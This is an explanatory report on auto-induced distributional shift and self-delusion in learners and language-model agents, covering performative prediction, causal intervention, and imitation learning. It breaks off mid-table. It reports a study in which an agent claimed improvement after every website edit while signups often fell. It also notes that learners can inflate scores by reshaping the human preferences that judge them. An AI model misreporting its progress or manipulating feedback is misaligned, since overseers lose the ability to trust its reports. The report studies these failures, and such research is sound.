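# Auto-induced distributional shift: when a learner's actions generate its own training data

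## How a learner's outputs become its training data

Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system's outputs change the data it receives. For example, a traffic service forecasts heavy congestion on the ring road at five o'clock, drivers read the forecast and take other routes, and at five the ring road is half empty. Sensors record light traffic, and those records are added to the data used for next week's forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the opposite case, in which the service forecasts a quiet road and drivers fill it. Both forecasts may have been reasonable given past traffic, but they failed because drivers acted on them.

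The term (shortened below to "auto-induced shift") comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). They use it for any learner, meaning any program that adjusts itself to data, and distinguish it from shift that would have happened without the learner. For example, if a crash predictor was trained on summer driving, snow in December will change its data whether or not the predictor is in use.

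Auto-induced distributional shift can be what the designers want. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an alarm that alerts drivers to imminent collisions. If it works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash never happens. Grading the alarm by how many warnings preceded a crash would therefore make it look useless, and retraining it on those records might teach it to stop giving warnings. Krueger and colleagues judge a shift by whether it serves the designers' goal, which for the alarm was fewer collisions. A news recommender that scores better by making its readers more predictable fails this test, because its designers wanted it to get better at predicting the readers it already had.

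### The assumption of fixed data

Most of machine learning relies on the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every example comes from one fixed probability distribution and no example influences another. This assumption lets developers use past error to estimate future error. They can hold back a tenth of the data from training, measure the model's error rate on it, and expect about the same rate after release.

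The traffic service violates both parts of the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed. Its data are not identically distributed because traffic differs under different forecasting models, so replacing the model changes the traffic the new model has to fit. They are not independent because Tuesday's traffic depends on Tuesday's forecast, which depends on Monday's log. Holding back a tenth of the data doesn't protect against this, because that tenth comes from a period when another model, or none, was publishing the forecasts.

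A learner predicts an outcome *y* from inputs *x*. Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur, P(*x*), and concept shift is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, P(*y* | *x*). Krueger and colleagues illustrate both with news. An outlet that runs inflammatory stories may cause covariate shift by attracting readers with extreme views and driving moderates away. It may cause concept shift by running fake stories, because exposure to a fake story tends to make people rate it as more accurate (the illusory truth effect), which may change what a given reader clicks on next time. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of the field by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), notes that a system for sorting patients by urgency can change who arrives at the hospital without changing the link between symptoms and illness. An ageing population also changes who arrives, but that shift is not caused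 by a model.

After pure covariate shift, what the learner has learned about moderate readers remains accurate, but it may have too few examples of the readers who now visit. Concept shift makes what it learned outdated. A site-wide click rate cannot distinguish the two. Clicks on angry headlines may rise because moderate readers left, or because they stayed and came to like such headlines.

### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

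Economists and sociologists worried about this long before anyone trained a recommender. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern published a book appraising economic forecasting, which he had written at Harvard. Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014) recounts that he dismissed the Harvard Economic Service's forecasting curves because he thought an economy was too complex for the regular patterns forecasters looked for. He also had a more basic objection to forecasting, that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." He compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes pursuing an evenly matched Professor Moriarty, with each trying to guess what the other will guess. This regress gets worse when more than two people are involved.

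The sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He describes a hypothetical solvent bank that fails because a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. The prophecy is false at first but causes the behaviour that makes it true. The prophet can then cite the course of events as proof, and Merton called the result a "reign of error". He observed that this does not happen in astronomy, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. He mentions the reverse pattern, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote but does not pursue it.

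In Merton's main example, which was real, white trade unionists of the time refused to admit Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Many were, because exclusion had left them few other jobs. Records from the segregated industries were equally consistent with the unionists' explanation and with the reverse, that exclusion caused the strikebreaking. Merton argued that evidence from industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers settled the question, because Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared there. This evidence was available only because those unions had changed their policy.

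Two papers in 1954 showed that a forecaster can, in principle, anticipate how people will react to a prediction and publish one that still comes true. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon, working independently, dealt with election polls. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner restate the argument in one dimension. Let *p* be the published prediction and R(*p*) the outcome that follows, both between 0 and 1. The prediction comes true if R(*p*) = *p*. The gap R(*p*) − *p* cannot be negative at *p* = 0 or positive at *p* = 1, so if R is continuous, the gap must be zero for some *p*, and that prediction will be correct after it is published. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several quantities at once.

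Suppose the ring road fills to 90 percent of capacity when the service forecasts an empty road, and every ten points of forecast congestion reduces traffic by five points, so R(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 90 percent then fills the road to only 45 percent, while a forecast of 60 percent fills it to 60 percent, so drivers who check will find that the second forecast was right.

The theorem is weaker than it may seem, partly because it depends on continuity. Suppose every driver avoids a road when the forecast is 50 percent or more, so that it runs at 10 percent in that case and at 80 percent otherwise. Then no single forecast comes true. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a fuller model of an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction can fail to exist there, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Even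 when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster would need to know R, including how far people believe the forecast, and might never learn it.

Seventy years on, the problem of finding the prediction has a fairly strong solution. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a learner can efficiently find predictions that stay accurate even as they influence outcomes, with no continuity assumption and without knowing R in advance. The learner publishes a prediction, observes the outcome and adjusts, using an algorithm designed to stay calibrated even against an adversary. The final predictor picks at random among the rules the learner tried, and this randomness makes a solution possible in the threshold case.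 The service can forecast just under 50 percent on four days in seven, when the road fills to 80 percent, and exactly 50 percent on the other three, when it empties to 10 percent. The average load is then 50 percent, as forecast. The proof covers predictions that change outcomes but not inputs, so it does not extend to a service that also changes who its users are.

Perdomo shows, however, that a prediction can be accurate in the sense of matching outcomes on every such test and still explain none of the variation in them. Suppose a fundraising campaign succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*, where *p* is the published forecast of success, because donors like to back winners. Only *p* = 0.5 matches the resulting probability of success, but that forecast is no more useful than a coin flip, and its expected squared error of 0.25 is the largest of any forecast. If the forecaster announces certain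 success instead, the forecast is ten percentage points too high, because the campaign succeeds nine times in ten, yet the expected squared error falls to 0.10. A comment on the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that a forecaster gains both by being accurate and by making the outcome easier to predict. Rewarding accuracy therefore does not reliably produce the honest forecast, even where one exists.

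### Observing a value and setting it

So far, this report has covered whether a prediction can come true. A learner must also work out what to conclude from data it helped produce. The tools for this come from the theory of causation, and they start with the difference between observing a variable's value and setting it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) works through a case with three variables. Cheryl sometimes suffers from a potassium deficiency (K), which she cannot feel. It makes her likely to eat a banana (B), and it makes her likely to get a migraine (M). Bananas do nothing to migraines. The diagram has two arrows, both out of K:

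B ← K → M

She is deficient on 20 percent of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each probability is 0.1.

An observer who sees Cheryl eat a banana learns something about her potassium level. She eats one on 26 percent of days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) and is deficient on about 69 percent of those days, so the chance of a migraine is about 0.65 given a banana, compared with about 0.12 without one. Updating on an observed value in this way is called conditioning.

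Now let a coin decide whether she eats one. The banana no longer carries any news about potassium, and the chance of a migraine is 0.26 whichever way the coin lands. This is intervening, and the notation is do(B). An intervention sets a variable by some process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism in place. In the diagram, it deletes the arrow from K to B. Randomised drug trials do this on purpose, so that education or insurance no longer influences who takes the drug. In symbols, summing over the two possible states *k* of her potassium:

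P(M | B) = Σ P(M | *k*) P(*k* | B)

P(M | do(B)) = Σ P(M | *k*) P(*k*)

Only the last factor differs. Conditioning revises the belief about the hidden cause, and intervening leaves it where it was.

K is a confounder, a variable that influences both an action and its outcome, so the two correlate more than the action's effect alone would explain. In Cheryl's case, the action has no effect on migraines, so the correlation comes entirely from K.

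Suppose a program that has learned from Cheryl's diary now plans her breakfasts. It gives her a banana, records it in the diary, and forecasts a 65 percent chance of a migraine, using the rule that predicted well when it only read the diary. The correct figure is 26 percent. The error arises because the program applies a diagram of how Cheryl came to eat bananas to a banana that the program chose, not because the diary is wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an agent that knows it is intervening would draw the diagram without the arrow from K to B, and then conditioning and intervening give the same answer.

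### Four routes from output to data

A learner can influence its own data in at least four ways, and they call for different repairs.

A learner may mistake its own action for evidence, as the breakfast program did. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the resulting errors self-delusions and find them in models that learn to predict an expert's behaviour and then act in the expert's place. Their opening example is an imagined fast-food assistant that generates the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" and then treats it as information about the menu. The error occurs even though the world has not changed and no data are missing. The fix is to change the updating rule so that the model treats its outputs as interventions and learns only from the observations that follow.

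A learner's data can also be limited by selective observation, in which it gets outcomes only for the cases it selects. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a police department that assigns patrols by algorithm records street crime mostly where the patrols go. A lack of records from other areas can then be mistaken for a lack of crime. To correct for this, the learner has to occasionally sample cases it would normally pass over and record its propensity, the probability with which it took each action, so that an analyst can weight the rarely sampled cases properly.

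Complete records would not solve the problem when a learner's actions change the outcomes it measures. Fybish and Susnjak begin with a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the payments harder to meet, and the applicant defaults. The bank records the default correctly, but it has no record of how the same borrower would have done at a lower rate. A model trained on this data will attribute to the borrower a risk that came partly from the interest rate. To find out how much the rate contributed, the bank needs either some variation in rates for reasons unrelated to the borrower or a trustworthy model of how borrowers respond to rates.

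Finally, a learner may change the people or the text that supply its labels, the answers it trains against. Krueger and colleagues warn that wherever human feedback enters training, a learner can improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. Recommenders learn from clicks by users whose tastes they have helped to form, and language models learn from a web that contains their own earlier output. This would be hard to notice from the training data alone, because the labels used to judge the learner change with its behaviour. Checking for it requires a source of judgement that the learner has not influenced, such as people who never used the system or text from before its release.

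Real systems tend to combine these routes, and fixing one can leave another in place. A recommender that shows mostly one kind of article sees few clicks on anything else, and those articles may also change what its readers like. Reweighting the clicks by propensity corrects for this selection, but the resulting estimate still describes tastes that the recommender may have altered.

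## Imitating agents that treat their own actions as evidence

The simplest setting in which Ortega and colleagues produce self-delusion has two boxes and a single choice.

### The two-box problem

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is opens that box. A model learns from many such rounds without being told what the expert knew. Let θ be the box with the prize, *a* the box opened and *o* what is inside it.

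As a forecaster the model does well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

and the model rightly forecasts a prize.

Now the expert leaves and the model has to choose. Since it does not know θ, it averages the expert's behaviour over the two arrangements and picks each box with probability one half. Suppose it picks box 1. If it enters that choice into the same formula, it again gets a probability of 1 that the box holds the prize, and it would have been equally sure of box 2 if it had picked that instead. It therefore expects a prize every time, although half the time it finds a frog.

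The 1 and the 0 in the formula are the expert's probabilities of opening box 1 under each arrangement. The coin's probabilities are ½ and ½, so the correct calculation is

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The chance of a prize is then ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, as it should be. Once the box is open, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

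where ∝ means "proportional to". The whole difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose *a* if θ were true. It belongs in the calculation when the expert chose the box, because the expert's choice carried news about the prize. A coin's choice carries none.

This can go wrong even when the expert is imperfect. If the expert opens the right box nine times in ten, a conditioning agent expects a prize with probability 0.9 but gets one only half the time. In this version, though, both agents know where the prize is after looking inside one box. The delusion does lasting damage when outcomes are too noisy for a single observation to correct it.

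### A bandit with five arms

Ortega and colleagues illustrate a noisy case with a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown payout rates. One of the five arms pays with probability 0.75, and the others pay with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and picks it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitating agent knows all these numbers but not which arm is best.

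Suppose the agent happens to pull arm 3. The table gives the factor by which the agent then multiplies its odds that arm 3, rather than a given other arm, is best.

| Result of pulling arm 3 | Conditioning agent | Intervening agent |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | × 18 | × 3 |
| It pays nothing | × 2 | × 1/3 |

The intervening agent learns only from the payouts. Each payout triples its odds that arm 3 is the best, and each pull that pays nothing divides them by three. The conditioning agent makes the same update but also multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6 after each pull, because an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best. A pull that pays nothing therefore still doubles the conditioning agent's odds. A bad arm pays about once in four pulls, and four pulls with one payout multiply the conditioning agent's odds by 144 and divide the intervening agent's by 9.

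Ortega and colleagues print three runs of twenty rounds for each agent, with arm 1 as the best arm. In one run, the conditioning agent pulled arm 3 nineteen times and collected five rewards. In another, it spent fourteen rounds on arm 2. In the third, it settled on arm 1, which its early choices happened to favour. The intervening agent tried four or five arms in each run and then concentrated on arm 1. Over the last five rounds of all three runs, it chose arm 1 fourteen times out of fifteen.

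These runs look too regular for the stated numbers. The expert picks the best arm only 60 percent of the time, so an agent imitating it, even one certain that arm 3 is best, would have about a one in ten thousand chance of pulling arm 3 eighteen times in a row, as happens in the first run. The printed runs may come from an expert that picks the best arm more often. The factors in the table still follow from the stated model, so the direction of the result holds, but the runs are weak evidence of how often an agent gets stuck.

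The intervening agent's behaviour is called Thompson sampling in the bandit literature. To choose an action, the agent draws one value of θ at random from its current beliefs and does what the expert would do if that value were true. This gives the same action probabilities as averaging the expert's behaviour over all values of θ, and it is easier to compute. Bandit researchers value the method because it keeps trying an arm for as long as that arm might be the best. Here the agent explores this way because it imitates the expert and updates its beliefs correctly, without a separate instruction to explore. The conditioning agent draws from its beliefs in the same way, but treating its own pulls as evidence has made it overconfident, so it stops exploring too early.

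A related shortcut fails for the same reason. Some designers train a model on recorded behaviour together with the final score, then ask it to generate the actions that go with a high score. If the fastest recorded car trips took place on empty roads, a model asked for a fast trip will drive as if the road were empty. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing the goal is itself an action, so conditioning on it brings in false information about θ.

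### Why the records cannot supply the causal diagram

To drop the factor P(a | θ), an agent has to know that θ came before *a*. In a different game, a host could wait for the player to open a box and then put the prize in it. The records would look the same, with a prize in every box opened. But choosing box 1 would now cause the prize to be in box 1, so the agent that expects a prize with certainty would be right.

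No number of records can distinguish the two games, because both produce the same joint distribution. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) makes the same point with the example of a farmer's sprinkler. A diagram in which slippery pavement leads to rain can fit the statistics as well as the sensible one, and only outside knowledge about pavements rules it out.

Standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, mostly avoids the problem because its designers conventionally leave the agent's choices out of the probability model. An action selects which distribution of outcomes applies and has no probability of its own, so there is no P(a | θ) to include by mistake. The problem arises when a designer trains one model to predict both actions and observations, which is how language models work.

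### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a training scheme that produces the right behaviour without anyone giving the agent a formula. In each episode, a simulator draws θ and shows it to the expert but not to the agent. The agent assigns probabilities to the expert's possible next actions, then draws its own action from those probabilities, carries it out and stores it in memory. The expert reveals what it would have done at that point only after the agent has acted. The agent's penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action.

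They call this counterfactual teaching, because the agent is penalized for misjudging an action that nobody took. That penalty does not include the agent's own action, and the training algorithm must not adjust the agent through the sampled action. For observations, the agent is trained in the ordinary way, with a penalty for misjudging what actually happened.

The scheme works because the agent's own choices in the training histories don't predict the expert's answers. Suppose there are two rounds with the same pair of boxes, and in the first the agent tosses its coin and opens box 1. Over thousands of episodes, the prize is in box 1 in half of these cases, so the expert's next answer is "box 1" half the time. An agent that leaned towards box 1 merely because it had opened it would be penalized. What it found in the box does predict the expert's answer, so the agent learns to use that. A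 proof in an appendix shows that, for a flexible enough agent, the policy with the lowest penalty treats all past actions as interventions and all past observations as evidence.

The scheme resembles DAgger, an older imitation method in which an expert labels the situations a student gets into. DAgger is meant to stop small copying errors from leading the student into unfamiliar situations, and it helps less as the student gets better at copying. Self-delusion persists as the agent improves, because more records and a larger model only make it more confident that whoever opens box 1 knows what is in it.

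Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can answer questions during training, but often only a file of demonstrations is available. Suppose the agent opens box 2 in an episode where the recorded expert opened box 1. The record doesn't show what would have happened next. Substituting a record that begins with box 2 doesn't help, since the expert in that record opened box 2 because the prize was there. Selecting records by their first action therefore also selects them by θ. This problem remains even if the file contains every possible sequence, and Ortega and colleagues left it open.

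Later work makes progress by adding assumptions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes information the expert had but the records omit from noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. In its example, an airline's staff set prices knowing about seasonal events, but the prices also depend on fluctuating operating costs that the staff did not know. If the noise adds to the action and dies out after a known number of steps, older history can be used to remove it, and fixed demonstrations are then enough to learn a policy that depends on the history. The staff's private knowledge remains unidentifiable. The learned policy can only estimate it from the history, which includes past actions. Once the policy is in use, those actions are its own, so the two-box error could return.

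One compromise is to learn from demonstrations first and correct the delusion later. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) measures delusion as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the informed policy and the policy a model learns without the hidden state. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and for the two boxes it is one bit, the information the expert had and the model lacked. Further training on the correct distribution removes the delusion. Most of the data can go into the first stage, where the model learns the rules of the game or the grammar of the language, and the correction needs comparatively little.

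### When the error disappears

If the model's input includes everything that guided the expert, conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same forecast. For example, if the input includes the prize's location, the model's own choice of box provides no further evidence about where the prize is. The forecasts also match when no hidden variable influences both the expert's actions and their outcomes.

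Very informative observations come close to this. A car's camera may show the road so fully that the expert driver had no relevant private knowledge. An action factor of 6 also hardly matters when an observation favours one hypothesis by a million to one. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible in many practical domains.

Conversation is a harder case because people write with intentions and knowledge that their words leave out, and a short prompt may contain little evidence of either. To handle this correctly, a model must treat a word it generated differently from the same word typed by a user. Three symbols with two possible values each give 8 possible histories, but 64 if each symbol is also labeled with who produced it, and in principle the model must learn the right forecast for every one. The distinction also matters for training, since a model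 retrained on a corpus that contains its own text will treat its earlier guesses as evidence from people.

### Testing language models for self-delusion

An agent can repeat a mistake without self-delusion. It may copy text from its context, or the same weakness may produce the same wrong answer twice. Self-delusion in the strict sense requires that the agent's own output changed its estimate of some fact, and that the output could not have caused that fact. The obvious test is to hide the output and see whether the estimate changes.

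Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, come close to running it. They asked language models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In some trials they added advice, supposedly from another model. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, changed its answer in 32.5 percent of trials when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. The trials without advice allow the cleanest comparison. With the first answer hidden, the model's confidence almost exactly matched that of an ideal Bayesian observer. With the answer visible, the model had no new information about the city, yet its confidence was 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and it never changed its answer.

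Copying alone does not explain this. In a second task, the model had to identify which of two numbers was even. When the experimenters replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one, it switched away from the displayed answer in 74.5 percent of trials, compared with 8.8 percent when the displayed answer was its own.

So Gemma's output changed an estimate that it should not have affected, but the cause may differ from the one in the two-box problem. A conditioning agent fails to distinguish its own choices from an informed expert's, so an answer from someone else should influence it at least as much as its own. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the first answer to another model, the effect disappeared. Gemma seems to have given the answer extra weight because it was its own, which looks more like commitment than confusion about whose answer it was.

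Models can apparently distinguish their own text from other models' text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares a language model trained only to predict text with the same model after further training as an assistant. The assistant's next-word predictions were markedly more certain when it read its own text than when it read other models' text, while the original model showed almost no difference. Assistant training therefore seems to give models the ability to make the distinction that correct updating requires, though Gemma's overconfidence suggests that they may use it in the wrong direction.

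*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that an earlier answer can also bias the answers to later, different questions, which again rules out simple copying. In base models and the smallest assistants, ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) account for all of this effect. In models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten account for only 28 to 40 percent, so a fix that targets a few components is unlikely to be enough for large models.

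Some results that look like self-delusion have simpler explanations. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave language models ten-armed bandits with a randomly generated history in which one action was repeated many times. Gemma2 with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent action 96 percent of the time regardless of its reward, compared with 14 percent for the 27-billion-parameter version. The small model behaves like the conditioning agent, but the study did not measure its reward estimates. Elsewhere in the study, models reasoned correctly about what to do 87 percent of the time but often took the greedy action anyway. Such an agent fails to act on its beliefs, so improving those beliefs would not fix the problem. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Models choosing between two equally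 good arms almost always started with the first one listed and stuck with it after an early win. The early reward was real evidence, although the models relied on it too heavily.

Long chains of routine steps are harder to classify. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model that sees its own past errors makes more of them. This fits the theory well if θ is read as the reliability of whoever is writing, because a page of errors is then evidence of a careless writer, and a text predictor should continue carelessly. Prompting models to check their work did not fully fix the problem, but showing them only the most recent turns helped a good deal. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), letting the model reason before each answer removes the effect.

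Deleting an agent's earlier output is a crude way of dropping P(a | θ), but in ordinary chat it can do surprisingly little harm. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) finds that replacing all of a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often preserves the quality of its answers while using about an eighth of the context. Deletion removes too much in a task like the bandit, where the agent can't interpret a reward without knowing which arm it pulled.

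### Agents that reread their own diagnoses

Many agents now keep notes for themselves between attempts, so an early error can stay in the context for a long time. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined Reflexion, a design in which an agent that fails a task writes a diagnosis and reads it before trying again. They used existing logs of gpt-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Of 134 environments, 50 needed at least one reflection. In 16 of those, at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections from these 16 environments named the object the task was about. In one environment, the task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all fourteen reflections concerned a tomato and a microwave.

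To test whether the notes caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 environments and wiped the memory before each attempt. The agent now solved two environments on the first attempt that had taken it seven and eight trials with memory. In the other fourteen it failed ten times even without notes, and they attribute these failures to a lack of ability. This explanation is hard to assess because they list how many trials the agent took to solve each of the fourteen with the original memory, fewer than ten in ten cases, yet count none of the sixteen as solved.

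The two recovered environments are good evidence that an agent's own notes can do harm. A diagnosis written without knowledge of the cause, and later read as a finding, also has the form of the two-box error. But the environment restates the task at every attempt, and when an agent can see θ, its own actions give it no further information about θ. An agent that writes "tomato" when the task specifies a mug is ignoring an observation, and dropping P(a | θ) from its updating would not make it read the task. Most of the 121 reflections are better described as a repeated mistake, though self-delusion may have contributed to what the agent believed about why it failed.

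The most effective fix replaced the agent's own account of each failed attempt with evidence from the log. A small program picked out actions that had returned "Nothing happens" and actions the agent had repeated, and added them to the prompt. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from 0 to 86 percent, though the agent solved only three of the sixteen environments. A newer model, gpt-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without this help and solved two environments. Correct reflections were evidently not enough to solve the harder chores.

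### Beliefs that form before the evidence arrives

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs directly. They collected 100 cases from ALFWorld in which an agent had overlooked something it had just been shown, such as a knife on the table it was searching. For each case they wrote a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact and compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no" before the agent's last action, after the action but before its result, and after the result.

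The agents had no strong view before acting, but afterwards they held a strong and wrong one, despite having no new information. Seeing the result then moved them slightly towards the truth, but on average they still favoured the wrong view. When the experimenters added a correct description of the surroundings to the prompt, the measured beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded more often.

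The theory predicts that a belief can appear after an action and before any observation, and no other study here has observed this directly. But an action is legitimate evidence about its own consequences. An agent that has just issued the command to pick up a key should expect to be holding it, and if the command fails, its error is a bad forecast. Strictly, only a changed belief about something the action could not affect, such as where the knife was all along, would be self-delusion. The probes covered both kinds of fact, and Wang and colleagues do not report them separately. They also chose cases in which the agent had overlooked the observation, so the persistence of the wrong belief is partly a result of how they selected the sample. An experiment could settle the matter by inserting randomly chosen actions into an agent's history and asking only about facts that predate them.

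The remedy makes the agent write down what it expects, compare that with what it observes, and state a revised belief. In a 3-billion-parameter model already trained with reinforcement learning, it raised success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 70.8 to 79.1 percent. It also did better than asking an agent to reflect several times, and used fewer words. The comparison step helps with a bad forecast as much as with a delusion, so we can't tell from the improvement which of them the agents had.

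### Loops that accept their own claims of progress

An agent's self-assessment can also mislead the system around it. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly edit a website's signup pages to win more signups. A simulator the agent could not reach counted the signups each version would get. After every edit, one of three gates decided whether the new version replaced the old: the agent's own report, a stronger model that read the pages and the changes, or the simulator's count. They ran each gate three times, with six edits per run.

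The agent claimed an improvement after all 54 edits, but signups had stayed level or fallen in 56 percent of cases. When the agent's own report determined whether an edit was accepted, every edit passed, and average signups rose from 33.3 to a peak of 95.0 before falling to 76.7. In one of these runs, three good edits, including the removal of needless steps and a clearer headline, raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added three standard marketing touches, among them a customer testimonial, and signups fell to 91 while it continued to report gains.

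If an agent makes a claim whether or not it is true, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence. The gate treated the claim as decisive, and in that sense the loop as a whole used its own output as evidence about the world. But the experiment gives little reason to think the agent deluded itself. It was as confident after the first edit as after the last, and nobody tested whether rereading its earlier claims made it more confident.

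The stronger model's results make self-delusion an even less likely explanation. That model had not written the edits and was instructed to reject by default, yet 44 percent of the edits it accepted lowered signups, and it rejected 37.5 percent of the real improvements. It had difficulty because the pages did not show how visitors would respond. When Park and Choi switched to a task where anyone could check success by reading the page, the same model made no such errors, but useless edits still got through half the time when judged by the agent's own report.

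Average signups reached 113.0 with the simulator as the gate, and still reached 110.0 when the agent learned only whether each edit had passed, not the numbers. These are pilot results from three runs per gate, and the simulator's designers decided which page features would attract visitors, so the size of the gaps could change on a real site. The simulator gate also passed an edit that removed email verification, and signups rose. The stronger model, which could not see the signup count, had rejected a similar edit on the grounds that it would only add unverified accounts.

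## Agents whose behaviour keeps a false causal model looking true

An agent can treat its own actions as interventions, learn only from what follows them, and still hold a false belief indefinitely. Dropping the factor P(a | θ) from the updating rule corrects the two-box error, but it doesn't help an agent whose causal diagram has an arrow pointing the wrong way. In *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, the economist Spiegler (2017) gives an example small enough to solve by hand, called "Dieter's Dilemma".

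### The dieter's supplement

Each day a dieter either takes a supplement (*a* = 1) or skips it (*a* = 0). They are healthy (*h* = 1) on half of all days, whatever they do. A chemical in their blood, the marker, is abnormal (*c* = 1) only on days when they are unhealthy and have skipped the supplement. The supplement costs *k*, and a day is worth *h* − *ka* to the dieter. The true diagram is

*a* → *c* ← *h*

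The supplement hides a sign of illness and leaves the illness alone, so the dieter should never take it. But the dieter believes

*a* → *c* → *h*

meaning that the supplement corrects the marker and a normal marker brings health. They have no fixed idea of how strong these effects are, and estimate them from a long diary. To predict health from the supplement, they combine the two arrows:

P(h = 1 | a) = Σ P(c | a) P(h = 1 | c)

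They estimate the first arrow correctly. The marker is always normal on days with the supplement and normal half the time without it. The second arrow causes the trouble. An abnormal marker always goes with illness. A normal marker occurs on every healthy day, which is half of all days, and also on unhealthy days when the dieter took the supplement. If *q* is the share of days on which they take it, then

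P(h = 1 | c = 0) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1/(1 + q)

The dieter therefore estimates the chance of health as 1/(1 + *q*) with the supplement and half that without it. The perceived benefit is the difference, 0.5/(1 + *q*), although the true benefit is zero.

The benefit a dieter perceives depends on how often they take the supplement. If they take it on a share *q* of days, they estimate its benefit at 0.5/(1 + *q*). Someone who never takes it therefore puts the benefit at 0.5, while someone who takes it almost every day puts it at about 0.25, because their diary is full of unhealthy days with a normal marker. At a cost of 0.4, the supplement seems worth buying only when *q* is below 0.25. A dieter who re-estimated the arrows from the whole diary each morning would take the supplement whenever their share so far was below a quarter and skip it whenever the share was above, so their intake would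 settle at about one day in four.

Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium, meaning that the agent's behaviour is the best available according to beliefs fitted to the data that the behaviour itself produces. For any cost *k* between 0.25 and 0.5, the dieter takes the supplement on a fraction *q* = (1 − 2*k*)/(2*k*) of days. In that range they waste *kq* = 0.5 − *k* per day, so a price cut makes them worse off. At a cost of 0.4 they lose 0.1 a day, and at 0.3 they take the supplement two days in three and lose 0.2 a day.

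*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives a slightly different version of the story, in which a dieter who always takes the supplement sees no correlation between marker and illness and concludes that the supplement is useless. But Spiegler's definition allows for an occasional missed day. If the dieter is ill on that day, the marker is abnormal, which is enough to keep the perceived benefit at 0.25. A dieter who can buy the supplement for less than that will take it every day.

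*Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2014) had earlier applied the same structure as the diet example to a government that likes both public spending and growth. Growth is high in half of all years regardless of policy, and debt is high only when the government spends in a low-growth year. The government wrongly believes that debt causes low growth. It would do best to spend every year, but it cannot settle on that policy if it values growth at more than twice the benefit of spending. If it values growth at four times that benefit or more, never spending is a personal equilibrium.

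### What the diary would show

The dieter's diary contains everything needed to refute the diagram. Over 1,000 days at *q* = 0.25, it would look on average like this:

| | Healthy, marker normal | Unhealthy, marker normal | Unhealthy, marker abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the supplement | 125 | 125 | 0 |
| Skipped it | 375 | 0 | 375 |

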